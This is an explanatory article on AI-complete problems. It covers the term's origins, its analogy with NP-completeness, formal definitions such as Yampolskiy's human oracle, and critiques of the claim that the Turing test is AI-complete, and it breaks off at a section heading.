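# AI-complete problems and the limits of machine intelligence

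## What "AI-complete" means and where the term came from

Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) call a problem AI-complete when they believe that fully solving it would require a machine with general, human-level intelligence. The term dates from the 1980s, when programs did well on small, self-contained tasks but badly on things most people do easily, such as following a newspaper article or making sense of a street scene.

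Translation is a standard example. Alex_Altair and Costanza R (2012), in *AI-Complete*, a short wiki entry on the AI Alignment Forum (a website for AI safety research), explain that understanding arbitrary language seems to require broad general knowledge. In the English sentence "The box was in the pen," the pen could be a writing tool or an enclosure for a small child, and a translator into another language will often have to choose between two unrelated words. Both readings are grammatical, so the translator has to know that boxes are usually larger than writing pens and smaller than playpens. In "The pen was in the box," the writing tool is the likelier reading. A programmer could add the sizes of pens and boxes as a special rule, but the next sentence may depend on what guests eat at weddings or how lawyers address a judge. Nobody can list all such facts in advance, and people who call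 translation AI-complete suspect that nothing less than general knowledge of the world would be enough.

### The analogy with NP-completeness

The word "complete" comes from computational complexity theory, the branch of computer science that compares how much computation different problems require. In this field, a *problem* is a general question and an *instance* is one case of it. An example of a problem is "Given a guest list, a record of who knows whom, and a number k, are there k guests who all know one another?" An instance of it is the same question about one party, with four named guests and k set to 3.

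A *reduction* is a method that turns every instance of one problem into an instance of another, so that solving the second solves the first. Suppose a host has a program that answers the question above, but wants to know whether a party includes k people who are all strangers to one another. She can flip the record for every pair of guests, so that acquaintances become strangers and strangers become acquaintances, and run the same program. Say Ann knows Ben, Carl and Dana, and no other pair has met. In the flipped record, Ben, Carl and Dana all know one another and Ann knows nobody. The program finds Ben, Carl and Dana, who are mutual strangers at the real party. With n guests there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs to flip, so the conversion stays fast as the party grows.

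A computation runs in *polynomial time* if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the input, and theorists treat such computations as fast. The class NP contains the yes-or-no problems for which a proposed solution can be checked in polynomial time. One example is deciding whether the guests at a party include a group of a given size who all know one another. Checking a proposed group is quick, but finding a large one among thousands of guests may not be. A problem is NP-*hard* if every problem in NP reduces to it in polynomial time, and NP-*complete* if it also belongs to NP. This problem is NP-complete, so a fast method for it would give a fast method for everything in NP. No one has found such a method or proved that none exists.

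An *oracle* is an imagined component that answers any instance of a given problem on request. Theorists use oracles to ask what else a machine could do if that problem were already solved.

The distinction between "complete" and "hard" carries over to AI. An AI-hard problem is at least as hard as an AI-complete one and may be beyond what people can solve, although many writers casually treat the two words as synonyms. The analogy is otherwise loose. NP has an exact definition, and problems are shown to be NP-complete by proof. Richard Karp proved this for 21 problems in 1972, and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy used Karp's work as the model for his own attempt to define AI-completeness formally in a 2012 paper, *AI-Complete, AI-Hard, or AI-Easy*. The people who first used the term had no defined class of problems and no reductions, so they relied on judgement about what a solver would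 need to know.

### From laboratory slang to an encyclopedia entry

The term is usually attributed to Fanya Montalvo, a computer scientist who worked at MIT among other places, but the evidence is thin. Yampolskiy credits her with proposing it in the 1980s, but gives Wikipedia as his source. Mallery's *Thinking About Foreign Policy* (1988), a report on the use of AI in international relations that began as a master's thesis at MIT, uses the term in a footnote without crediting anyone for it there. His acknowledgments list Montalvo among some twenty people whose conversation had informed the work. This is consistent with Montalvo coining the term and colleagues picking it up in conversation, but does not prove it.

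Erik Mueller used the term in print a year earlier, in a doctoral dissertation on daydreaming. He called daydreaming another AI-complete problem, reasoning that anyone who could solve any one problem in AI could solve all the others. In *Towards a computational theory of human daydreaming*, Mueller and Dyer (1985) had already argued that people use daydreaming to rehearse plans, learn from failures and successes, support creativity, regulate emotion and motivate themselves. On that view, a complete model of daydreaming would have to model much of the rest of the mind. Their program, DAYDREAMER, combined a generator of imagined scenarios with a memory of past experiences.

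Mallery's footnote concerns natural language. Human coders at the time had to reword political texts before a program could parse them. He expected this to continue in some form, because a full solution to language processing would require a full solution to AI. He also expected a series of better partial systems, each reducing the amount of rewording needed. Even in this early use, the label described the complete problem and did not rule out useful partial progress.

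The same report helps explain why the idea appealed to researchers in the 1980s. The commercially successful AI programs of the time were expert systems, which applied hundreds or thousands of hand-written rules to one subject. Mallery estimated that a moderately complex one took about two years to build. He wrote that such systems worked when the subject was tightly bounded and changed little, and when the rules already contained all the relevant knowledge. Outside those bounds they failed abruptly, a weakness that researchers called brittleness. Doctors checked the diagnoses of medical expert systems before acting on them. Mallery also linked recent stock market volatility to trading programs that followed a price trend and lacked the common sense to recognize that it had become absurd. Adding rules did not obviously fix these failures, because each new rule could interact with the old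 ones in unforeseen ways.

By 1991 the term had entered the Jargon File, a glossary of programmers' slang, with a note that it came from MIT and Stanford. The entry, which Yampolskiy reproduces, defines a problem as AI-complete if solving it presupposes building a human-level intelligence, or "in other words, just too hard." Its examples are a system that sees as well as a person and one that understands and speaks a language as well as a person. According to the entry, all attempts at these problems up to 1991 had failed because of the amount of context and "intelligence" involved, even though both look like modules that could be built separately.

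A year later, Stuart Shapiro gave the idea a more academic form in the *Encyclopedia of Artificial Intelligence*. He named four AI-complete areas and gave a reason for each, though some reasons are stronger than others.

- **Natural language understanding.** Understanding language takes encyclopedic knowledge, so a complete language system would be a complete intelligent system. The premise is plausible, but the conclusion goes further. A system could hold an encyclopedia's worth of facts and still be poor at using them to plan or to learn.
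- **Problem solving.** Any area of AI consists of problems to solve, so all of AI is problem solving. This is true by definition, and for that reason tells a researcher little about any particular problem.
- **Knowledge representation and reasoning.** Reasoning uses stored knowledge to produce new knowledge, and Shapiro held that storing and reasoning together are both necessary and sufficient for general intelligence. This is a substantive theory of intelligence, and someone who thinks that perception or action matters just as much would reject it.
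- **Vision.** Interpreting an image may need general intelligence if "interpreting" has a broad enough meaning. Shapiro stated that condition himself. Naming the objects in a photograph falls well short of it, and explaining why the people in the photograph are laughing may not.

The label then spread widely. Yampolskiy collects problems that published work has suggested are AI-complete, including common-sense planning, foreign policy, working out which sense of a word a writer intends, and managing changes to biomedical vocabularies. A team that met an AI-complete problem could pay or persuade people to do the hard part. Amazon's Mechanical Turk paid workers for small tasks thought to be beyond the programs of the day. Volunteers at Distributed Proofreaders corrected the errors that scanning software left in digitized books.

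### Three claims in one word

Calling a problem AI-complete can mean any of the following, and people who use the term often mean all of them at once.

- *General intelligence is necessary.* No machine can fully solve the problem unless it roughly matches a person across most cognitive tasks.
- *Narrow systems will fail.* No program that engineers build or train for this one kind of task will ever solve it.
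- *One solution serves for all.* A machine that solves this problem can also solve every other AI-complete problem.

The Jargon File definition includes the need for general intelligence, but not the claim that solving one AI-complete problem would solve the others. Mueller's remark about daydreaming concerns only the second claim. Shapiro made both claims about knowledge and reasoning.

Evidence can count against one of these claims without counting against another. If engineers trained a system only to translate, and it acquired the knowledge and reasoning ability of an educated adult in the process, general intelligence might still have been necessary, but the forecast about narrow training would be wrong. If a system learned the sizes of pens and boxes from patterns in billions of sentences and translated as well as a professional, but could not plan a simple journey, then general intelligence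 was not necessary for translation, and solving one problem did not solve the rest. With large language models, which now translate among many other things, these questions are no longer purely hypothetical.

The claim that solving one AI-complete problem would solve them all also requires a way to convert one problem into another. To use a translator as a journey planner, for example, someone would have to supply a method for posing journeys as translation exercises and reading the route off the result. In complexity theory, a reduction provides such a method. Shapiro supplies no reductions, arguing instead that a machine that solved one problem would have to be intelligent, and that an intelligent machine could then solve the others. That inference may be sound, but it depends on the claim that solving the first problem requires intelligence, whereas a reduction would work regardless of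 how the solver operated.

All three claims also depend on what counts as a full solution. Even people haven't solved translation if the standard is perfection. "As well as a human" is a more usable standard, but it doesn't specify which human or what range of texts.

### Turing's imitation test

In 1950 the British mathematician Alan Turing proposed what is now the best-known test of whether a machine has general intelligence, as opposed to skill at one thing. A human judge exchanges typed messages with two hidden parties, a person and a machine. The judge may raise any subject, and both parties try to convince the judge that they are the human one. The machine does well if judges cannot reliably tell which is which. Typing hides voice and appearance, so the judge has only the content of the replies to go on.

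Writers often describe the test more loosely. Mallery, for instance, speaks of convincing "an unwitting person" that they are dealing with a human. This version is easier to pass, since someone who does not suspect a machine has no reason to probe for one. The length of the conversation and the skill of the judge similarly affect how hard the test is to pass.

The test is relevant to AI-completeness because the judge can raise any subject. The judge can ask about pens and boxes, then request a poem, then dispute a line in it. Yampolskiy later argued formally that passing the test is an AI-complete problem.

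### Narrow systems, general systems and limits

The systems in this debate differ in breadth and level of ability. A *narrow system* is a program built or trained for one kind of task, such as a chess program or a medical expert system. *Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) is a system that roughly matches a person across most cognitive tasks. *Superintelligence* is a system far above human ability across nearly all of them. A narrow system can be far better than any person at its task without being progress toward AGI or superintelligence.

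By 2012, chess programs dominated all human players, including world champions. Chess was long a symbol of human intellect, but Yampolskiy classes it as not AI-complete. He argues that a starting position on a standard board can encode only a limited amount of information, so chess problems cannot express the questions of a Turing test.

How hard a task is for people is therefore a poor guide to how hard it is for machines. Some tasks that are hard for people are easier for machines, and vice versa. Mallery observed that relatively simple programs could reproduce much specialist expertise, while the common sense of ordinary people remained almost impossible to capture. People find chess hard partly because they can hold only a few lines of play in mind at once, a limit that machines need not share. Alex_Altair and Costanza R write that problems called AI-complete tend to have human-level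 performance as their standard, and that there may be many problems that AI systems can solve and people cannot.

An AI-complete problem, if any exist, sets a minimum level of capability for a machine that solves it, but doesn't limit how capable machines can become. Showing that a task is beyond every machine requires a different argument, such as a proof that no algorithm for it can exist or a physical bound on what any computer can do.

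## Formal definitions and the claim that the Turing test is AI-complete

Twenty years after the term first appeared in print, nobody had proved any problem to be AI-complete. John McCarthy, who coined the name "artificial intelligence" in the 1950s, conceded this in *AI-completeness* (McCarthy, 2007), a note to a mailing list on the foundations of mathematics, but still thought the notion worthwhile. His candidate was deciding whether a sentence of first-order logic is valid. First-order logic is a formal language for statements about "all" and "some" objects, and a sentence is valid if it holds however one interprets its terms. McCarthy reasoned that a machine able to decide validity, and to find the objects that such sentences claim to exist, could solve any problem that people can write in the language.

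In *AI-completeness*, a reply posted the next day, Shipman (2007) objected that this problem looked AI-hard and would be AI-complete only if Church's thesis failed. Shipman meant the version of the thesis that says a person calculating by fixed rules can compute only what an algorithm can compute. Alonzo Church and Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm decides validity, so if the thesis holds, people cannot decide it by calculation either. An AI-complete problem must be easy enough for people to solve but hard enough that every other problem people can solve reduces to it. McCarthy's candidate may well be hard enough, but people can't solve it.

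A precise version of these requirements has to specify which problems people can solve. The four main attempts at a formal definition, made between 2003 and 2013, differ mostly in how they do this.

### Hardness by agreement

The earliest attempt came from computer security. Free email providers wanted to keep out programs that opened thousands of accounts a minute. In *CAPTCHA* (2003), von Ahn, Blum and colleagues analysed automated tests that most people pass and current programs fail, such as typing out a distorted word. Using a method from cryptography, they assumed that some problem was beyond current programs, then proved that anyone who broke the test had solved that problem.

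"CAPTCHA: Using Hard AI Problems for Security" defines an AI problem as a triple (S, D, f). S is a set of instances, D is a probability distribution that determines how often each instance comes up, and f gives the right answer to each. In a test where a website asks users to read a distorted word, S contains the distorted images, D describes how the website picks one, and f maps each image to its word. The definition also requires that some fraction of people can answer instances drawn from D correctly with a probability above a threshold δ.

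A program is a (δ, τ) solution to a problem if it always answers within time τ and is correct with probability at least δ. The problem is (δ, τ)-hard if no current program is such a solution and the AI community agrees that one is hard to find. For example, suppose the problem is reading a word, with δ = 0.9 and τ = one second. If the best program reads 60 percent of words correctly within the time limit, and researchers agree that a program that reads 90 percent would be hard to build, the problem is hard at that setting. It stops being hard once someone builds such a program.

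The gap between people's and programs' pass rates doesn't need to be large for a test to work, because the website can repeat the test. Suppose people pass a single round 90 percent of the time and a program passes 30 percent of the time. If the website requires at least seven passes in ten rounds, about 99 percent of people get through, and about 1 percent of the program's attempts do.

Von Ahn and colleagues asked readers not to inspect their definition "with a philosophical eye," since they did not mean it to capture every problem in AI. The definition allows people any amount of time to solve an AI problem, even hundreds of years. The researchers also conceded that if humans can pass a test, nobody can prove that every program will fail it, because on a mechanistic view the human brain is itself a program that passes. They noted that many AI researchers expected programs to solve all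 hard AI problems eventually.

Yampolskiy objects that this definition makes hardness a matter of democratic consensus. A larger gap, for a theory of AI-completeness, is that the definition does not involve general intelligence. Reading distorted words was a hard AI problem in this sense, and narrow systems later learned to do it. A "hard AI problem" in the security literature is therefore not the same thing as an AI-hard problem.

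### Counting human and machine work

In *Towards a theory of AI completeness* (2007), Shahaf and Amir proposed a model of computation that includes a person. A Turing machine is an idealized computer that processes its input step by step under fixed rules. Their *human-assisted Turing machine* can also query a human. The model rates a method by a pair of quantities, the human's work followed by the machine's work. Shahaf and Amir hoped this would let researchers measure progress across AI as a whole, where previously each problem had its own measure.

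In the simplest version, the human is an oracle who answers certain yes-or-no questions in one step. Yampolskiy describes three refinements from the same paper, in which the human may need more time for longer questions, may be right only with some probability, or may do better when paid.

Theorists express the work a problem requires as a function of its input size, n. O(1) work stays within a fixed bound however large n gets, O(n) work grows at most in proportion to n, and O(n²) work grows at most in proportion to its square. Šekrst (2020), in *AI-Completeness*, a chapter on the idea's relation to deep learning, reports that Shahaf and Amir put the likely complexity of converting printed text into machine-readable text at ⟨O(1), poly(n)⟩, meaning that the human's work stays within a fixed bound however long the text is and the machine does the rest in polynomial time.

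The Turing test requires more human work, and how much more depends on whether the human remembers the conversation. Suppose a judge types 20 sentences, and the machine passes each one to a human who supplies the reply. A human who remembers the conversation reads 20 sentences in all. A human who remembers nothing must read the whole history each time, which means one sentence for the first reply, two for the second, and 20 for the last, for a total of 1 + 2 + … + 20 = 20 × 21 / 2 = 210 sentences. An intermediate case counts each request to the human as a single step, however much text it contains.

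| The human | Cost pair | Human and machine work, 20 sentences | Human and machine work, 40 sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| remembers the conversation | ⟨O(n), O(n)⟩ | 20 and 20 | 40 and 40 |
| sees the history each time and takes it in at one step | ⟨O(n), O(n²)⟩ | 20 and 210 | 40 and 820 |
| sees the history each time and reads it sentence by sentence | ⟨O(n²), O(n²)⟩ | 210 and 210 | 820 and 820 |

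A machine that passed the test unaided would reduce the human entry to zero, and one that needed help with every tenth sentence would reduce it most of the way. The pair can therefore record partial progress, unlike the word "complete". But it measures only how much the machine asks, not how hard the questions are. In the one-step version, identifying a smudged letter and explaining a joke count as the same amount of human work. The scale also can't distinguish a machine that needs one fact from one that needs a human to do all its thinking in a single answer.

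### The human oracle

Demasi, Szwarcfiter and Cruz (2010) observed in *A Theoretical Framework to Formalize AGI-Hard Problems* that difficult problems such as translation seem to share some kind of hardness, and they looked for a formal way to identify such problems. In Yampolskiy's summary, they divide problems into three groups. Non AGI-Bound problems are of no interest to researchers who work on general intelligence. AGI-Bound problems require human-level intelligence. AGI-Hard problems are at least as hard as any AGI-Bound problem.

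To put translation in the second group, "requires human-level intelligence," a researcher must already know that no narrow system can translate, which is what people disagree about. The grouping names the disputed property but provides no way to test for it.

Yampolskiy's 2012 definitions avoid this by starting from what people can do rather than what the task requires. He imagines a *human oracle*, a component that takes in a string of text or other data and returns another string, as if a cooperative person were answering. It has two forms, HumanBest and HumanAverage. HumanBest can do anything that any human mind can do, so it combines the abilities of a chess master, a Finnish poet and a heart surgeon. HumanAverage returns the average decision of all human minds or, where an average makes little sense, pools their answers in some other way.

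The oracle may use a computer only to change the format of a question, for example to play a video that a person could not understand as a string of ones and zeros. Yampolskiy rules out other uses because an oracle with free use of a computer would combine human abilities with everything computers can do. He suggests that "Computer-Complete" and "Animal-Complete" could name the corresponding classes for other kinds of solver.

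With the oracle in place, he gives four definitions.

- An **AI problem** is any problem that the human oracle can solve.
- A problem is **AI-complete** if it is an AI problem and some polynomial-time algorithm can convert any AI problem into it.
- A problem is **AI-hard** if some AI-complete problem is polynomial-time Turing-reducible to it.
- A problem is **AI-easy** if it is polynomial-time Turing-reducible to some AI problem.

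A *Turing reduction* is more permissive than the one-to-one conversion in the party example. The algorithm may call an oracle, meaning a solver for the other problem, many times and do its own computing between calls. Counting the dogs in a million photographs is AI-easy by this definition, since a program can query the oracle for the number of dogs in each photograph and add up the answers. The label "AI-easy" is misleading because it also covers every AI-complete problem, since every AI problem reduces to itself.

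Yampolskiy's *Turing Test as a Defining Feature of AI-Completeness* (2013) repeats these definitions and adds a class of C-Complete problems, where the C stands for consciousness. Šekrst explains that these are problems of artificially reproducing a human mind's internal states. The oracle for them takes an input and produces only a new internal state of its own. Nobody outside the oracle could check such an answer, so methods that compare outputs cannot be used.

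### The proof for the Turing test

Yampolskiy argues, with a short proof, that the Turing test is AI-complete and that it is the first problem anyone has shown to be so.

1. The Turing test is an AI problem. It measures whether the test-taker performs like a human, and human oracles perform like humans by definition.
2. Take any other AI problem. Because the human oracle can solve it, each instance consists of an input string that encodes the question, and there is an output string that encodes the answer.
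3. Turn the input string into a question that the judge puts during a Turing test, and treat the output string as the reply that the judge expects.
4. This conversion only copies text from one place to another, so it runs in polynomial time.
5. Every AI problem therefore reduces to the Turing test, which makes the test AI-complete.

For example, the problem of working out which sense of a word a writer intends can be reduced to the Turing test. The judge asks, "In 'The box was in the pen,' what kind of pen is it?" A test-taker who passes replies that it is an enclosure for a child, and the program running the reduction returns that reply as the solution. Yampolskiy adds that one could in theory build a complete Turing test by drawing one question from every problem the oracle can solve.

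The proof depends on the judge's freedom to ask anything. An instance of the Turing test can be any text, so the judge can state another problem directly. Most other problems have a fixed format. An instance of the guest-list problem, for example, has to be a list of guests and acquaintances, so anyone who wants to use it to solve a scheduling problem must find a clever way to represent appointments as guests.

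### From the Turing test to other problems

Once one problem is AI-complete, a researcher can show that another is at least as hard by reducing the first to it. Yampolskiy's rule of thumb is to check whether instances of the new problem can encode everything a Turing test judge might ask, and whether their solutions would supply the replies. Unless a critic is named, the criticisms below are inferences from his definitions, not published objections.

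In the first case, **question answering**, the program rephrases each of the judge's statements as a question, sends it to a question-answering oracle and returns the answer as its reply. Yampolskiy requires that questions be able to refer to earlier ones. He writes that if each question had to stand alone, machines of the day could readily solve the problem, and he cites IBM's Watson, which had performed remarkably well against human champions of the quiz show *Jeopardy!*.

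A ban on follow-up questions would not by itself make the problem easy, because a single question can contain a whole conversation followed by "What would a person say next?" Shahaf and Amir's forgetful human receives requests of this form. Such a question differs from a quiz clue in its length and the freedom of its content.

The argument for **speech understanding** reduces question answering to it. A text-to-speech program reads each written question aloud, and a speech-understanding oracle handles the recording. This works only if "understanding speech" includes answering what the speaker asked, since a system that only transcribed speech, even perfectly, would return the written question. Yampolskiy does specify human-level understanding, but that already includes question answering, so the reduction does little more than change the format.

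Chess fails the rule of thumb because a position holds too little information. Each of the 64 squares is empty or holds one of twelve kinds of piece, so there are at most 13⁶⁴ arrangements. A position can therefore encode at most about 237 bits, or roughly 30 characters of ordinary text at eight bits each, which is too few even for "The box was in the pen. What is the pen?"

Capacity cannot be the whole explanation, though. A generalized chess played on a board of any size could encode questions of any length, but a program that played it perfectly would still be no use for explaining a joke, because nobody knows how to set up a position whose best move reveals why the joke is funny. A contributor to the 2007 mailing-list thread *AI-completeness* went further and conjectured that no two-player strategy game is AI-complete if people can follow its play reasonably well. The contributor admitted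 that this might seem surprising, since chess and go belong to higher complexity classes than theorem proving when size is bounded.

Programming is Yampolskiy's example of a problem that is AI-hard without being AI-complete. He defines it as turning a description in ordinary language into source code that meets all the description's explicit and implicit requirements. For example, a student asked to write a tic-tac-toe program knows without being told that it should not take an hour over each move. As of 2012, he wrote, no software could program in this sense outside strictly restricted domains.

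The reduction turns each statement S in a Turing test into an assignment to write a program that responds to S with a statement indistinguishable from an average human's. The assignment may include the full transcript to remove ambiguity. A solver for programming could therefore pass the test, so programming is at least as hard as the Turing test. Yampolskiy then argues that programming is not an AI problem, because human oracles cannot solve many of its instances. His example is "Write a program to pass Turing Test," which humans were not known to be able to do.

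That example cannot settle the matter, because if engineers write such a program, the assignment was within human ability all along. To support the claim, he needs an assignment that has a solution no person could find, and he doesn't supply one. The reduction is also less about programming than it appears, since the simplest correct answer is a one-line program that prints a suitable reply. All the difficulty lies in choosing the reply, which the solver has to do before writing any code.

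In his results for NP, Karp showed how to rebuild a problem about logical formulas inside problems about graphs, sets and schedules, which do not look like logic. The problems Yampolskiy connects are more alike, because question answering, speech understanding and programming, as he defines them, can all take arbitrary text as input and produce arbitrary text as output. His reductions move the same question from one format to another. Researchers would learn much more if someone reduced conversation to vision or to walking across a crowded room. Yampolskiy lists vision among the strong candidates for AI-completeness but does not offer a reduction for it.

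### The plausible person and the best of all minds

The weakest step in the proof is the third, which requires the judge's expected reply to be the oracle's answer. HumanBest combines the best abilities of everyone alive, but passing the Turing test requires only imitating a plausible person, who would not know most of what humanity knows.

Suppose the AI problem is to identify a rare liver disease from a list of symptoms. A few specialists can do it, so HumanBest can too. The reduction sends the list to a machine that is excellent at the Turing test. The machine replies, "No idea, sorry. I'd see a doctor about that." This is a perfect reply in the test because most people would say something similar, but it doesn't identify the disease. The reduction therefore fails, since it has to turn *any* correct solution of the second problem into a correct solution of the first. A machine that answered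 every question at the level of the world's best specialist might even reveal that it isn't human, since no single person could do that.

Switching to HumanAverage closes part of the gap. The only AI problems are then those for which the pooled answer of ordinary people is correct, and a plausible person will often get these right too. But this makes the class much smaller, excluding liver disease diagnosis, the translation of Finnish poetry, and most of mathematics. Yampolskiy acknowledges that many AI problems have no single acceptable answer, and for some of them he suggests aggregating opinions, as in the "wisdom of crowds." This helps when people are estimating the number of beans in a jar, but it is unclear whether aggregating a million poems would produce a poem.

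A person might plausibly dodge even an easy question. In 2014, a chatbot called Eugene Goostman made the news for supposedly passing a Turing test. In *My Conversation with “Eugene Goostman,” the Chatbot that’s All Over the News*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson recounts asking it for a straightforward answer on how many legs an ant has. The program suggested a number between two and four, perhaps three, and remarked on how fruitful the conversation was. Aaronson doubted that Turing had imagined judges who would accept evasion or banter as an answer, and the reduction works only if judges reject such answers.

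One could build that refusal into the rules by giving the judge an answer key and requiring the test-taker to give the oracle's answer to every question. Yampolskiy's complete test, with one question from every solvable problem, is similar. But the result is a test of everything people can do, and every human-solvable problem reduces to it because it was built to include them all.

An examination that can include any question is AI-complete almost by definition, and complexity theory has similar problems. One asks whether a given program would accept some input within a given number of steps. It is NP-complete almost by definition, because every problem in NP already has a program that checks solutions. The theory became useful in 1971, when Stephen Cook showed that a problem of independent interest, deciding whether a logical formula can be true, is also NP-complete. AI-completeness has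 no established counterpart to Cook's result, which would be a proof that some ordinary task, one that does not already accept every possible question, encodes all the others.

### Finite people and polynomial time

Yampolskiy's definitions also require conversion in polynomial time. This condition restricts how fast the conversion time grows as inputs get longer without limit, but the questions people can answer have a maximum length. Someone who read 250 words a minute for a hundred years without sleeping would read about 13 billion words. No person can answer a question longer than that, and there are only finitely many shorter ones.

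A finite set of questions has a finite table of answers. If conversations run to at most 1,000 characters, drawn from an alphabet of 30, there are roughly 30¹⁰⁰⁰ of them at full length, or about 10¹⁴⁷⁷. The observable universe holds about 10⁸⁰ atoms, so nobody could build the table. That doesn't matter in complexity theory, because the table still exists as a mathematical object, and a program can contain it and look up any answer within a fixed time. Every AI problem is then solvable in polynomial time, so the requirement that was supposed to separate fast conversions from slow ones doesn't rule out any conversions.

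Under this definition, even spotting a checkmate in one move counts as AI-complete, at least for yes-or-no questions. People can solve the chess problem, which satisfies one condition. The other is satisfied because a polynomial-time program can convert any yes-or-no question that people can answer into a chess position. The program looks up the answer in the table inside it, then outputs a position in which White can give checkmate on the next move if the answer is yes, or a position in which White can't if the answer is no. Anyone who can spot a checkmate can then "solve" the original question by looking at the board. Something similar would happen in ordinary complexity theory if every NP problem had a fast solution, since almost every problem in NP would then count as NP-complete.

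A defender of the proof could reply that the human oracle can be idealized just as real computers are. Computers are finite too, but complexity theorists model them as Turing machines with unlimited time and memory. This reply has some force, but the cases differ. The guest-list problem has a definite right answer for a party of any size, whereas it is unclear whether there is any fact about what a person would say in reply to a remark a trillion words long. To extend the oracle that far, someone would have to specify what a person with unlimited memory and patience is like, and the definition leaves that open.

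The table also bears on what passing a test could prove. Shieber (2006), in *Does the Turing Test Demonstrate Intelligence or Not?*, notes that verbal behaviour indistinguishable from a human's can seem an incontrovertible criterion for intelligence. The philosopher Ned Block argued against this criterion by imagining a machine that stores every sensible conversation in memory and recites the next line. Such a machine would do as well on the test as any person, but few people would call it intelligent. Von Ahn and colleagues ruled out a practical version of the same trick. They describe a test in which the test-taker judges whether paragraphs make sense, with some of the paragraphs taken from a large secret book. They do not count it as a CAPTCHA, because an adversary who obtained the book could succeed without advancing the state of the art.

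The obvious remedy is to set a numerical limit on the solver's size. Regan, a complexity theorist and chess master, makes a general case for this in the position paper *Human-Computer Complementarity*. He points out that Turing stated his ideas about machine thought without regard to complexity, and calls for more emphasis on concrete limits of time and hardware than on growth rates. Some algorithms with excellent growth rates are so slow at realistic sizes that Regan and a co-author call them "galactic." A concrete version of the Turing-test claim would specify the length of the conversation, the maximum size of the program and the time allowed per reply. A program small enough to run on a real computer could not contain the table of 10¹⁴⁷⁷ conversations, so it would have to work out at least some of its replies.

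Where to set the size limit is a matter of taste. In the mailing-list discussion *AI-completeness*, Harris (2007) thought it seemed like cheating to allow a very large neural network as a solution to an AI-complete problem. But a network with a trillion adjustable numbers is vastly smaller than the table, so although it may have memorized many common exchanges, it can't have memorized them all. A limit strict enough to exclude such a network would need some justification other than excluding memorization.

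### Solving the test and passing one

In the proof, a "solver" for the Turing test handles every possible conversation correctly. The reductions show that any question people can answer can be asked in conversation, so a solver could answer all such questions. A machine that passes a real test may not be able to, since passing only requires handling a few conversations well enough to fool some judges.

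A machine can pass a Turing test by chance because the judge asks only a sample of the possible questions. Suppose a machine gives a reply no human would give to 5 percent of the questions a judge might ask. If the judge asks 20 questions at random, the chance that none of them exposes the machine is 0.95²⁰, or about 36 percent. At a failure rate of 1 percent, the chance is about 82 percent. A skilled judge does better than random by probing for weaknesses, and a longer test helps, but neither guarantees that the machine would give a humanlike reply to every question.

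Time is a further restriction. Chow (2007), in *AI-completeness*, another message in the mailing-list discussion, observed that a task's timeframe seems very important, since people take years to write great novels and do first-rate mathematics. A judge can type "Please write a great novel" in a few seconds, but a person could plausibly decline, and one who accepted would still be writing long after the test ended. Von Ahn and colleagues allowed people centuries to solve an AI problem, but warned that a CAPTCHA that takes people a long time is probably useless.

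Yampolskiy proposes that any problem shown to be AI-complete would make a good alternative test of whether a machine has reached human level. That would be true for a perfect solver, but for a real machine the value of the test depends on which instances the examiners choose and how many they try. The triple used by von Ahn and colleagues was designed for a more modest purpose than the human oracle, but it has an advantage here. It includes a distribution D, so a claim about a program's success always refers to a particular mix of instances.

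Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, defines AGI relative to a family of tasks, a distribution over them, a measure of performance and a budget of resources. He derives from this definition that there is no notion of AGI independent of the distribution, and that arbitrarily small changes in the distribution can make a system stop qualifying. If he is right, the question "Does this machine have general intelligence?" is incomplete without a specified distribution of tasks. Someone who prefers another definition can resist these results, but they do remove one reading of the Turing-test proof, in which success at one all-purpose task would certify general intelligence for every purpose.

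In another recent formal treatment, Panigrahy and Sharan distinguish whether a system is accurate from whether the people who rely on it trust it. Applied to the Turing test, this distinction means that a machine could be able to answer everything people can, even if no conversation of practical length would give anyone sufficient grounds to believe that it can.

### What later authors made of the definitions

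Šekrst rejects von Ahn and colleagues' request that philosophers stay away from the definition. She argues that philosophy is unavoidable because solving an AI-complete problem is supposed to mean creating a machine with human-like understanding. She concludes that AI-complete problems still lack a complete mathematical formalization, despite Yampolskiy's attempt. She also invokes John Searle's Chinese Room, a thought experiment about someone who produces fluent Chinese replies by following a rulebook without knowing any Chinese. On Searle's view, a computer could give the same output as the human oracle for every input and still not understand. Yampolskiy's definitions cannot address this possibility because they are based only on comparing inputs and outputs.

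Her other argument is about how exact a solution needs to be. The travelling-salesman problem is to find the shortest round trip through a set of cities. Its decision version is NP-complete, yet people in the experiments Šekrst cites found routes close to the best known ones. Similarly, deciding whether a certain three-node neural network can be set to fit its training data perfectly is NP-complete, but engineers routinely train far larger networks to do useful work because they accept settings that are good enough. She asks why AI should have to do better than people when people are the standard. A reduction must work for every instance, which makes it a strict way to judge systems that only need to succeed about as often as humans do.

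She is less persuasive where she treats a program that reads CAPTCHAs as having solved "an AI-hard problem." Reading distorted text counted as hard in 2003 because experts agreed that no program at the time could do it. Nobody has reduced the Turing test to reading distorted words, so the program's success is not evidence that it solved an AI-hard problem as Yampolskiy defines the term. Her examples also don't support her closing suggestion that computational complexity seems to be the only factor limiting progress toward AGI. If anything, they count against it, because they show that a program can perform well despite a discouraging complexity result.

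Sven Groppe and Sarika Jain, in *The Way Forward with AI-Complete Problems* (2024), return to a meaning close to the original informal one. They call a problem AI-complete if a machine needs artificial general intelligence to reach human-level performance on it, and they hold that current systems can solve only restricted versions of such problems. Demasi and colleagues had tried to formalize the same idea, and both definitions have the same weakness, which is that one must already know what performance on a task requires before calling it AI-complete.

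Part of the difficulty may be that AI has no settled way to describe tasks. Thórisson, Bieger and colleagues compare AI with aeronautics, where an engineer can vary the wind speed and measure how an aeroplane's stability changes. They report that AI has no framework for varying tasks this methodically. Without one, researchers cannot easily say how much harder a conversation becomes when the judge is more skilled or the subject more obscure. The term "AI-complete" has also remained largely informal. Alex_Altair and Costanza R note that people have attempted formal definitions, but most who use the term want to convey the kind of difficulty a problem has.

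## Controlled tests: imitation, common sense, pictures and puzzles

Yampolskiy's complete Turing test would include a question from every problem people can solve, and nobody can run it. Researchers have instead run short Turing tests on real systems, along with tests of common sense, vision and abstract reasoning that narrow programs seemed likely to fail. Machines now do well on most of these tests, so researchers can ask whether success required general intelligence.

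### Turing tests with one witness or two

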